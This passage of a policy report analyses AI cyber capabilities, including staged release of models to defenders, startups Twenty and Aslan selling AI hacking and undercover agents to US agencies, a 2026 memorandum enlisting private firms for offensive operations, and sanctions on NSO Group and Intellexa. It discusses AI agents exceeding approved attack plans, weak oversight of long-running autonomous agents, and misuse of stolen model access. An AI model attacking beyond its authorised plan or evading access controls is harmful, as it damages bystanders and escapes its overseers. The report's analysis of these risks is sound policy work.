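where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears. The benefits that other people get from the model, such as privacy or repairs to shared software, count only if they raise profit. Suppose that permanent control causes ten more units of harm than publication, because defenders go without, and that χ is a tenth. The laboratory then prefers control if selling restricted access brings it more than one extra unit of profit. The bias can also run the other way, when a wide release is more profitable and strangers bear most of the damage. Commey's formal results rank the policies for society, so they don't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

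### A game of release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order in which people get a model. In its scenario, a laboratory first commits to a release plan, and then a defender and an attacker race over each flaw, one step at a time. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users install gradually. The attacker has to build an exploit, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from a fix that has already shipped. A better model raises the chance that each attempt at a step succeeds.

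A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. In this example, every step except shipping the fix and launching the attack succeeds with the same probability in each round, and the route through a shipped fix is left out.

| Release plan | Defender's chance per step | Attacker's chance per step | Fix ships, average round | First attack, average round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
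| Neither side has the new model | 25% | 25% | 13 | 9 |
| Both get it at once | 50% | 50% | 7 | 5 |
| Defender gets it first | 50% | 25% | 7 | 9 |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up the fix, but the attacker still strikes first, four rounds sooner than before. Only the third plan puts the fix ahead of the attack. Landolt and colleagues also find that in the full game, equal improvements do not help the defender and can leave it worse off. When they set the success rates using estimates from a panel of language models, an early release to defenders is best for both the defender and the laboratory across the range of estimates they tried.

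Several assumptions favour that answer. The attacker stays a generation behind until the public release, whereas Commey lets attackers find substitutes in the meantime. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delay, which leaves out any gain from promoting its own security products or holding shares in customers. The model also has a single defender, so it cannot show what happens to a startup or small hospital that the laboratory leaves off its list. Other simplifications work against the result or are neutral. For example, the attacker aims only to do as much damage as possible, although real attackers have costs.

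The proposal to favour defenders predates both models. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) called it differential access in *Asymmetry by Design* and described three approaches for developers: "promote access" for low-risk abilities, "manage access" for riskier ones, and "deny by default" for the most dangerous. They argue that even under "deny by default", some defenders should get the ability early so that they can prepare for attackers who have it. The choice of approach depends on what the model can do and on the defender's role and maturity.

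Anthropic's first Mythos release looks like "deny by default" with exceptions, and the later levels at both laboratories look more like managed access. Startups that sell attacks as a service are hard to fit into such a scheme. They may help hundreds of small defenders who would never qualify for access themselves, but the laboratory has not vetted these customers.

### Ways round the laboratories

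Attackers can buy or steal an approved customer's access. The NCSC lists illegally resold access among the causes of cheaper attacks, and both programmes have rules meant to make such misuse harder. At its lowest level, Anthropic requires the keys that software uses to reach the model to expire within seven days. It bans these keys at higher levels and will ban them at every level from 15 December 2026. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September. These measures make stolen credentials less useful, but they would not stop a dishonest employee at an approved firm. To guard against that, the laboratories rely on monitoring, limits on user numbers and, at Anthropic's higher levels, the firm's own assurance that it runs background checks.

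Open-weight models are a bigger problem because people can use them without an account. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched its April abilities by October or early November. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Benchmarks may miss abilities that matter in real attacks, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

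Commey's formula for a head start gives a sense of what six or seven months is worth. In the main example, selected defenders take 4.8 months on average to put protection in place. If skilled attackers take an average of 6.5 months to find a substitute and the laboratory never publishes the model, the chance that a defender finishes first is

6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 4.8) = 58%

If the laboratory publishes after six months, the chance falls to 51%. A defender that needs a year to repair its systems has only a 35% chance even if the model stays closed. On these assumptions, faster repairs would help as much as longer secrecy, and access to a model would do little for an organisation without the staff to act on what the model finds.

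The restrictions could also push some legitimate startups towards open-weight models. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days or try OpenAI. It can also download an open-weight model and build its product on that, and then no laboratory monitors how the firm or its customers use the model.

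## Twenty and the US government as buyer of AI cyberattack tools

Most of the startups described so far sell tests to the owners of the systems they attack. Twenty instead builds AI systems for breaking into computers without their owners' consent, and sells them to American military and intelligence agencies. Proof of ownership is irrelevant here because the agencies' permission to attack comes from their own legal powers. The important questions are how the agencies use those powers and how a venture-backed company behaves when it depends on one very large buyer that keeps its purchases secret.

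### Twenty's money and its known contracts

Joe Lin and several colleagues founded Twenty in 2024. Lin had led government business at Expanse, a security company that Palo Alto Networks bought for $1.25bn in 2020. Expanse's co-founder Timothy Junio led Twenty's seed round. The startup worked out of public view until November 2025, when it announced that it had raised $38m in total (Twenty, 2025). The venture firm Caffeinated Capital led the latest round, and General Catalyst and In-Q-Tel also invested.

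In the same month, Forbes reported that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, had signed a contract with Twenty worth up to $12.6m. This appears to be the company's largest contract whose value is public. In June, Twenty announced a $100m Series B led by Accel at a $1bn valuation (*America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises $100M Series B*, 2026). In July, Khosla Ventures invested another $30m at a $1.2bn valuation, bringing Twenty's total funding to $168m.

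The July valuation is about 95 times the $12.6m ceiling of the Cyber Command contract. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, often over several years, so Twenty's annual income from that contract is probably well below $12.6m. But Twenty also has other military and intelligence contracts, which Lin declined to describe to Axios. In the company's 2025 announcement, Junio praised its business leaders for having "landed over $100M in government contracts". He seems to have meant over their whole careers, so the figure is a poor guide to Twenty's sales.

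The investors are therefore paying mostly for sales that Twenty has yet to make. For Khosla to earn the 31% a year that venture investors typically require, Twenty would have to be worth about $6bn in 2032, even if it never issued another share. The sales this implies depend on how much a buyer would pay for each dollar of annual revenue:

| Price per dollar of annual sales | Sales needed for a $6bn valuation | Equivalent number of $12.6m contracts, each paid in full every year |
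|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.2bn | 95 |
| $10 | $600m | 48 |
| $20 | $300m | 24 |

If Twenty sold for the same price as Expanse, Khosla would gain about 4%. An investor who thinks failure is likely would want a larger gain from a success.

Jon Chu, the Khosla partner who led the investment, says the United States and its allies need an "AI-native cyberwarfare prime" and that Twenty is it. A prime, or prime contractor, holds the main contract for a programme and hires other firms to supply the parts. So Khosla is betting that Twenty will win large programmes, not just sell a tool to the established defence companies.

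There is some evidence for that demand. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September that the military received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). By then, officials had previewed a Pentagon strategy built around offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). However, unmet requests do not show that the military has money to buy software. If it lacks trained operators or ways into its targets, AI tools may relieve only part of the shortage. If the delay lies in getting approval, they may not help at all.

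Demand also depends on politics. Lin told Axios that the current administration was the first to call for making offensive cyber a national priority. Most of Twenty's investors will probably still own their shares when another president takes office in 2029.

### What Twenty says about its systems

Twenty's brief descriptions of its products have come to put more emphasis on human judgement. In November 2025 the company said it built "intelligent and autonomous end-to-end systems" for every stage of an offensive operation, and did not mention human control. By July 2026 it had dropped the word "autonomous" and described its systems as keeping human judgement "at the center", with careful evaluation and controlled deployment. Washington Technology reported in June that the tools still required human judgement.

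Twenty may have changed the product, or only how it describes the product now that the company is well known. Neither description makes clear when a person has to decide. An officer might approve each command before an agent runs it, or might approve 500 targets in the morning and read a summary in the evening. Twenty could describe either arrangement as human judgement, but only the officer in the first would be likely to catch an agent attacking the wrong machine.

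Lin testified before the House Homeland Security Committee in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. He argues publicly that deterrence in cyberspace works only when adversaries face "credible consequences", citing Chinese hackers who have embedded themselves in American infrastructure. He may be right, but he is also asking lawmakers to support a policy that would increase his company's sales.

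People outside the government and the company can check little of this. The public does not know which AI models Twenty's systems use, where it gets its exploits, whether agencies have used the systems in live attacks, or how often an agent has gone beyond its orders. Twenty says it works for "the United States and its allies" but has not named any allied customer. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a target that learned how an attack worked could block it. Publishing the number of operations that went wrong would reveal much less, but neither Twenty nor its customers do so.

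### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The government has also been creating new demand for private help with offensive cyber operations. A draft strategy from late 2025 called for private businesses to help attack foreign hackers, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). The final strategy, published in March 2026, promised incentives for companies to disrupt hostile networks but did not expressly authorise them to carry out operations. Defense One (2026) reported that by April private firms were already bidding for offensive work, even though the policy's limits were unclear.

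On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, that set up a programme for such firms. The programme covers secret break-ins to gather information ("cyber surveillance operations") and operations that disrupt, alter or destroy systems or data ("cyber effects operations").

Suppose a ransomware gang has locked a hospital's files. The hospital could pass what it knows about the gang to a participating company under a commercial agreement that the company must disclose to the government. The company would submit a plan of attack to the National Coordination Center, a unit of the Homeland Security Task Force. Officials would check that the target was a foreign criminal group and that the plan would not disrupt another agency's operation. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland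 Security, would have to consult each other and approve the plan in writing. The company could then break into the gang's server on the government's behalf. If it found the server was in the United States, it would have to stop, limit the data it kept and report the mistake immediately.

Only American companies can join. They must show technical skill, a record of successful cyber operations, secure premises and vetted staff, and officials must review each company at least once a year. The rules must leave room for small firms as well as large ones, though requiring a record may favour those that have already done classified work. The memorandum allows the two departments to require a bond of at least $1m, which a company loses if it breaks its contract, but does not oblige them to, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, describes the bond as compulsory. A $1m bond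 is less than 0.1% of Twenty's valuation, so the threat of losing its main customer would matter far more to Twenty.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff, both lawyers, point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) that the memorandum leaves unclear whether someone more senior could approve one. This limit also doesn't rule out many serious mistakes. For example, an attack on a rented server might injure no one but destroy the records of a dozen innocent businesses that share it.

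The law firm WilmerHale interprets the programme as a framework for government contractors that does not let victims "hack back", or attack their attackers on their own initiative (*Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation*, 2026). That reading fits the text, since a company can act only with written approval and under government direction.

The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still arranging the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. If the posts it was filling included the two directors', the deadline almost certainly passed without finished procedures. The government does not appear to have published any by early December,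 though it could have issued them privately, since part of the memorandum is classified. No company seems to have announced that it has joined, and the White House did not answer when The Record asked in August whether any had agreed to. The directors must report to the White House on the programme by 8 February 2027, but they do not have to publish the report.

### Aslan

Aslan, founded in 2025, hopes to benefit from the same policy. Its AI agents pose as people in criminal forums and Telegram channels to collect evidence. Khosla Ventures, which also backs Twenty, and XYZ Venture Capital led a $20.8m funding round, according to Axios' *Aslan raises $20.8M for AI undercover agents*. Aslan had ten employees at the time.

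Its chief executive, Chase Reid, said the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and other agencies had worked with Aslan, mostly in short trials. In one case Aslan's agents ran for 21 days, and two of them got into a small Telegram group where six people were planning to smuggle migrants or goods across the Mexican border. Reid said the agents could also carry out "cyber effects" and that much of the company's work was "applicable" to the new programme.

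Aslan fits the programme better than Twenty does. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Homeland Security Investigations, will sign the contracts. Twenty's known customers are in the military and the intelligence agencies, which have their own authority for cyber operations and do not need the memorandum to buy its tools, so the programme would be an extra market for the company.

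Reid said that a human oversees every agent, but also that the agents ran autonomously for three weeks. Both can be true if the overseer checks in from time to time, though that is much looser supervision than most readers would picture. He also ruled out any domestic operation that would target or monitor Americans. That promise is hard to keep in an anonymous forum, where an agent may talk to someone for weeks before learning their nationality. A later chief executive could also drop the promise, though the company could make it firmer by writing it into its contracts.

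### How a single buyer changes the incentives

A firm that sells only to American agencies has little trouble controlling who gets its product. It offers no online sign-up or free trial, and a criminal cannot buy the product by posing as Cyber Command. When all its rivals sell to the same government, firms have little commercial reason to skip customer checks. The government can require logs, tests and secure premises from all of them, so none loses business by complying.

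The seller has much less control over what the buyer does. Its staff may never learn which targets an agency chose. Even if they objected to one, they would be in a weak position to refuse, because a company with a single customer loses all its sales when it turns that customer away. Other buyers could replace some of that income, but the most likely ones are other governments.

Selling to the government also changes disclosure. XBOW wins customers by publishing flaws, but Twenty's customers want them kept secret. The government largely decides, through its own process, whether to report a flaw or keep it. Twenty therefore has to impress investors in other ways, such as by citing its backers and its staff's military experience.

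Private investors may not be allowed to see what Twenty's systems do, so In-Q-Tel's investment is especially useful to them as good evidence that the agencies want the product. It provides little evidence about whether anyone checks how the agencies use it.

Venture funding probably pushes these startups most strongly to find more buyers. If the US government alone cannot provide $300m or more in annual sales, allied governments are the obvious next customers. Twenty has mentioned them in its publicity since 2025, while Aslan has kept to the American market "for now". Allies differ widely in how closely their courts and parliaments supervise hacking. Each sale would also give the tools to people whom American officials do not oversee, unless the US government set conditions on their use when it approved the sale. Neither startup is publicly known to have sold abroad, so foreign sales remain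 a prediction to check as their investors approach an exit.

The August programme creates another incentive, because the companies propose the targets. If the government pays for each operation, a company earns more by finding more gangs to attack, and officials will rely partly on its evidence that it has the right target. If victims pay, as the provision for commercial agreements might allow, the gangs that rob wealthy companies will probably get the most attention. Paying companies a fixed fee to be available would avoid much of this. Cooper and Chertoff expect later contract notices to deal with payment, since federal law generally stops agencies from accepting free work.

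### The case for using private firms

American consumers reported losing more than $20.8bn to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which argues that criminals thrive because they face no meaningful consequences. Technology companies often see an attack before the government does because it passes through their networks. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that these firms could add speed and scale to efforts against ransomware gangs and scam operations. It also expresses cautious hope that a larger and faster American effort would help deter hostile states, but gives no example of this working.

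Startups have their own reason to support the programme. CSIS describes the present system for buying offensive tools as rigid and largely closed to small firms, which it says hurts the United States in its competition with China. Aaron Turner, an adviser quoted in IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), thinks talented people could now form a startup and win the sort of contract that used to go to the big firms around Washington. The law firm Steptoe says in *Private Sector Hackers* that a new industry of offensive contractors might follow.

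Supporters can also point out that vetting, written approval, annual reviews and a bond amount to far closer supervision than XBOW's or Aikido's customers accept. Unlike a lawsuit, these controls also apply before an operation takes place.

This supervision is in tension with the promised speed. If two directors need half a day to review each plan properly, they can approve about 500 a year, which AI agents could write in an afternoon. The memorandum tells the National Coordination Center to use automation to streamline the programme, and it will be tempting to automate the review too. Limiting the number of plans to what the directors can read would keep the supervision meaningful but give up much of the scale.

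The campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike shows that companies and police can do a lot without breaking into computers, as long as internet providers cooperate. Private hacking would help most in countries where providers do not cooperate, above all Russia, but an attack on a criminal there is also most likely to affect the state.

### The case against

The memorandum excludes a group as a target only if it is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. A gang with some state support could therefore still be a target, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, although CSIS reads the text as forbidding attacks on any state-associated group. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that targeting such proxies may even be a priority.

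State hackers and criminals are difficult to tell apart. North Korean state hackers steal money, and some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar overlap in Russia. CSIS warns that telling them apart could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Its analysts want the government to give companies a list of approved targets. That would slow the programme, but it would also remove most of the incentive for companies to inflate the number of gangs worth attacking.

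A government that protects or profits from a gang may treat an attack on the gang as an attack on itself. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings of this and of the risk of blaming the wrong party. Steptoe expects that retaliation could fall on the participating companies and on other businesses. The danger may be physical, because the administration counts Mexican drug cartels among its targets and companies have told officials they fear for their staff. Companies already do plenty of offensive work for the US government, but the programme would extend this risk to firms with less protection than a military contractor.

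American law makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission but exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The programme relies on that exemption, but no court has directly ruled on whether it covers a private company acting for an agency. State and foreign hacking laws are a separate legal risk, and a company's insurer might refuse to cover any of this work.

AI agents make contractors' legal position worse. The Supreme Court recently held that contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for acts it did not order or authorise. Cooper and Chertoff conclude that an agent that exceeded its limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could leave the company to pay for the damage. The company could also lose its bond, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack*. This gives startups an unusually strong reason to keep their agents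 within the approved plan, though the threat is weaker in practice because the victim of a secret operation in another country may never find out whom to sue.

CSIS proposes that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then reconsider. This would attract cautious firms, but it would also remove one of the few consequences a company faces for harming a stranger. Protecting companies only for what the directors approved, and having the government compensate innocent victims, would reassure firms almost as well while leaving them responsible for anything their agents do beyond that approval.

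## What blacklisting, sanctions and lawsuits did to NSO Group and Intellexa

The American government, a customer of Twenty and Aslan, acted against NSO Group and Intellexa after foreign governments aimed the two companies' phone spyware at American officials. It put both companies on the Entity List and later froze the American assets of Intellexa and several people linked to it. WhatsApp sued NSO, and a Greek court convicted Intellexa's founder. Few intrusion vendors have faced this much pressure, and researchers have kept looking for both firms' spyware since.

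### What the Entity List forbids

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added two Israeli vendors, NSO and Candiru, and one firm each from Russia and Singapore to its Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said they were acting against American foreign policy and national security interests (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). Lawfare noted that the bureau seldom lists companies from allied countries and that Washington reportedly warned Israel beforehand.

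The list restricts what a firm can buy. Anyone sending a listed firm American goods, software or unpublished technical information needs a licence, and officials consider applications for NSO with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The rule also covers American goods resold from abroad, so a German dealer needs a licence to sell NSO an American server. An American researcher also needs one to sell NSO an exploit.

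The list does not stop NSO from supplying Pegasus to any government that Israel allows, or Americans from lending NSO money or buying its shares. Treasury sanctions are much broader. According to the law firm Willkie (2024), they freeze a party's property held by Americans, generally bar Americans from dealing with it, and extend to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

| What an American might do | Firm on the Entity List | Firm under Treasury sanctions |
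|---|---|---|
| Sell it equipment or software | Needs a licence, usually refused | Forbidden |
| Buy its products | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Lend to it or buy its shares | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Hold its money or property | Allowed | Must freeze it |
| Supply a subsidiary that is not itself listed | Usually allowed until at least January 2027 | Forbidden if the firm owns half or more |

The last row may change. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending Entity List controls to affiliates of certain listed firms, then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a supplier still breaks the rules if it knows its goods will end up with the listed firm, but it has less reason to ask whether they will.

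In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which represents journalists suing NSO, says the ban covers spyware linked to human rights abuses, including NSO's. The order doesn't apply to state or city police forces, so they could still buy Pegasus.

### NSO's fall in value

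In 2019 NSO's founders and the private equity firm Novalpina, which promised better governance, bought out Francisco Partners, another private equity firm. Lenders put up about $500m for the purchase, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. They rarely lend the full value of a company, so they presumably thought NSO was worth much more.

NSO lost money for years after the November 2021 listing. After a restructuring in 2023, its lenders transferred its shares to a Luxembourg holding company owned by Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders. Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, tried to buy NSO that June and failed. In October 2025 a group of American investors led by Simonds agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars, in a deal that would also free it from its debt. If the price was $50m and all of it went to the lenders, they recovered about ten cents on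 each dollar lent.

The purchase of NSO was legal because the Entity List does not cover investment. If the Treasury had sanctioned the company, as it did Intellexa, the same purchase would have been a serious offence.

### How much of the fall the listing caused

Some of NSO's other troubles at about the same time affected its sales more directly than the American listing did. Every foreign sale of Pegasus needs an Israeli export licence, and Israel tightened its rules around the time of the listing. If Israel refuses a licence, NSO loses that customer immediately, whereas the American listing leaves the customer free to buy. Researchers and journalists had also been finding Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists and officials for years, which made it embarrassing to own, particularly for democratic governments.

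The debt made any loss of sales much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that NSO earned $80m a year before interest and paid 10% on its $500m loan:

$80m − $50m = $30m profit

If the company's earnings halved to $40m, it would lose $10m a year, while a company without debt would still make $40m. At ten times earnings, the company's value would fall from $800m to $400m, which is less than it owed, so the owners' shares would be worthless.

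The listing probably made this worse by frightening people it did not legally bind. Lenders deciding whether to extend a loan, or governments choosing between two spyware vendors, would see a risk that Washington would go further. When the listing came out, BNN Bloomberg quoted a prediction that it would immediately affect companies that work with NSO. The Knight Institute later wrote that the listing had reportedly posed a serious financial threat to NSO.

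NSO's later recovery suggests that the listing alone could not put it out of business. People familiar with the company told Calcalist that, while still on the list, it got close to breaking even under Lavie and even made a small profit. The WhatsApp lawsuit, as well as the listing, could explain the low sale price. The buyers were negotiating in 2025, when NSO faced a jury award of about $168m to WhatsApp, and they had to allow for the chance of paying it.

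Most likely, lost customers and bad publicity cut NSO's income, its debt turned the shortfall into insolvency, and the blacklisting deterred lenders and partners who might have rescued it. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the loss. A vendor with no debt would probably have fared better under the same blacklisting.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In 2019 NSO's customers used its Pegasus spyware to attack about 1,400 WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's servers. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in California. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168m. In October Hamilton reduced the punitive damages from $167m to $4m and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, as Kovacs reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (2025).

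American courts seldom let punitive damages exceed nine times the compensation. WhatsApp's compensation was only about $0.4m, because it covered the company's own costs and not the harm to the people under surveillance. The court therefore cut NSO's total bill to $4.4m, which lowered it from about $120,000 for each user attacked to a little over $3,100. Governments presumably pay far more than that to spy on someone, so the bill will not deter a vendor.

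The order to stay off WhatsApp looked more valuable than the money, but Meta has struggled to enforce it. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, saying WhatsApp had disrupted new attempts, similar to earlier NSO campaigns, to trick users into clicking on malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). It also accused NSO of testing its products on WhatsApp accounts and groups (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*).

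On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied on one witness, Meta security engineer Andrew Blaich, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing, including links to servers it believed NSO controlled. WhatsApp would not describe these signs in detail because spyware makers could then avoid them. Hamilton said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in withholding evidence, and that what it had supplied was not clear and convincing.

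Both sides have a point. A court cannot punish a company on the word of its opponent's employee, but if a platform has to publish its detection methods each time it enforces an order, those methods will soon stop working. Apple dropped its case against NSO in September 2024 because of the same concern. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now warned that demanding such disclosure would let the spyware industry do as it liked. A neutral expert could instead examine the evidence in private and report to the judge. NSO's lawyers would object to evidence they could not test themselves, but courts already handle trade secrets in roughly this way.

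The lawsuit brought out information that no blacklist had. Documents from the case suggest that NSO ran much of Pegasus, although it had always said that only its customers operated it, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

### The campaign to get off the list

NSO has spent more on lobbying in Washington than it now owes WhatsApp. Panagiotopoulos counts at least $7.6m in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024 and at least $190,000 in 2025. Some of this spending came before the US blacklisted NSO, so not all of it was a response to the blacklisting, but the Knight Institute puts the figure for 2022 alone at $1.5m. Spending on this scale suggests that the blacklisting hurt NSO.

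A committee of officials from the Commerce, State and Defense departments, among others, must agree before a company is removed from the blacklist. Under President Biden, NSO failed to get a meeting with the national security adviser, and in November 2023 it asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state, citing the war in Gaza. An official told Politico that no change was under consideration. NSO did little better at first under President Trump. In May 2025 its lobbyists asked to meet National Security Council officials, who refused because the lobbyists had not been open about the purpose of the meeting.

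Under its new owners, NSO named David Friedman as chairman in November 2025. Friedman was Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel. Calcalist's *NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover* presents the American takeover as a step towards removal from the blacklist. Friedman has said he will use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers. NSO's chief executive left in early 2026.

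Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership could make the listing redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies. This would only partly work, because although a new American company could buy American computers at home, sending them to NSO's engineers in Israel would still count as exporting to a listed firm unless the engineers moved to an unlisted company. In that case, NSO would also depend on the affiliates rule staying suspended.

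The US government does not appear to have removed NSO from its blacklist by early December 2026. Removal would not by itself let the FBI use Pegasus, which it obtained for testing in 2019, because the executive order would still apply. The White House reportedly does not plan to withdraw the order. Delisting alone would benefit NSO's owners by giving the company easier access to American suppliers and a better reputation with banks and foreign buyers.

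### New infections in Serbia and old ones in Poland

In October 2026 researchers confirmed a Pegasus infection on a device belonging to Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Otto (2026), in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*, reports that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, did the first analysis. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then concluded with high confidence that the infection dated from 2026. This was the second Pegasus case SHARE had confirmed in Serbia that year. A month earlier, SHARE had described a wave in which 14 people, including a member of parliament, were targeted with either Pegasus or NoviSpy, a spyware for Android phones.

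The attack on Đokić was "zero-click", meaning that he did not have to open a link or file. Such attacks need some of the most expensive exploits available. NSO could therefore still get or build them more than four years after the United States cut it off from American exports. This is better evidence of how well the listing worked than any figure for NSO's losses, because the listing's most direct purpose was to keep such technology from the company.

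Apple warned a second Serbian target, the organised-crime prosecutor Rade Bajić, that someone had attacked his device, but the researchers could not identify the spyware. They have not published proof of who ordered either attack, although NSO says it sells only to governments, and Krapiva says Israel has approved sales to Serbia.

Poland's cases are older and concern the spyware's buyer. Prosecutors announced on 1 December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party. The next day the prime minister, Donald Tusk, claimed that NSO "had full access" to what the spyware collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk, a political opponent of Law and Justice who says he was himself a target, published no evidence with the claim. NSO has long denied having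 such access and did not reply to questions.

Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. NSO could do both without reading intercepted messages, but it would probably notice if a customer attacked far more phones than a terrorism investigation needs, or phones in the wrong country. NSO says it does not know whom its customers target and ends contracts when it learns of abuse. If Amnesty is right about the monitoring, NSO could learn of abuse much sooner than it has claimed, and its safeguards depend on whether it chooses to look.

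### Sanctions on Intellexa

Intellexa makes the Predator spyware and operated through companies in Greece, Cyprus and elsewhere. Its founder, Tal Dilian, once commanded an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The Commerce Department put Intellexa on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned two people and five entities in the Intellexa consortium because Predator had targeted Americans, including government officials and journalists (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024)). These were the Treasury's first sanctions against a spyware organisation, according to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024).

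Sales continued. In September the Treasury sanctioned five more people and another entity, and officials said the group had gone on selling spyware after March (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Enablers of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024)). By then researchers had found signs of new customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates. Two confirmed cases came after the first sanctions:

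- In May 2024 somebody used Predator to break into the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist who had led the country's journalists' union.
- In summer 2025 Predator targeted a human rights lawyer in Pakistan.

*Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2026) concludes from the Angolan case that the sanctions did not stop Intellexa.

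Researchers at Recorded Future found that use of Predator seemed to slow in 2025, though customers were still using it in Iraq and probably Pakistan, and in Mozambique until at least late June. They warned that Intellexa had changed how it named its domains, which may have hidden some of its activity. Any slowdown could also have come from the publicity or the Greek criminal case. The timing fits the sanctions only loosely, since the new customers appeared in the months just after the first round.

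In December 2025 the Treasury took three people, but not Dilian, off its sanctions list. They were Merom Harpaz, a senior executive; Andrea Gambazzi, whose company had processed payments; and Sara Hamou, who specialised in setting up offshore companies and had provided managerial services to the group. The announcement gave no reason. The Treasury later told Reuters that the removals were part of a "normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025).

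If sanctions are meant to change behaviour, removing people who leave the business can be good policy, because it gives others a reason to leave. But others can see that reason only if the government explains why it removed the three executives. In The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*, Krapiva asked for evidence that they had cut their ties. Within two months of the removal, an Athens court convicted Hamou for her part in the Greek wiretapping affair, which dated from 2020 and 2021. The conviction does not show that she was still working for Intellexa in 2025, but it made the unexplained removal look worse.

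### The Greek prosecutions

The Greek scandal began in 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis found Predator on his phone. The opposition leader Nikos Androulakis later learned that he had also been targeted. Investigators counted 87 prominent targets, including government ministers and military officials. The head of the Greek intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their jobs. The government denied any political involvement, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence service and political officials of wrongdoing, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026).

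On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose Greek security firm had bought Predator. The court sentenced each of them to a total of 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve at most eight years, and suspended the sentences until the appeal, due in December 2026. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said this was the first time a court had sentenced an executive of a mercenary spyware company to prison.

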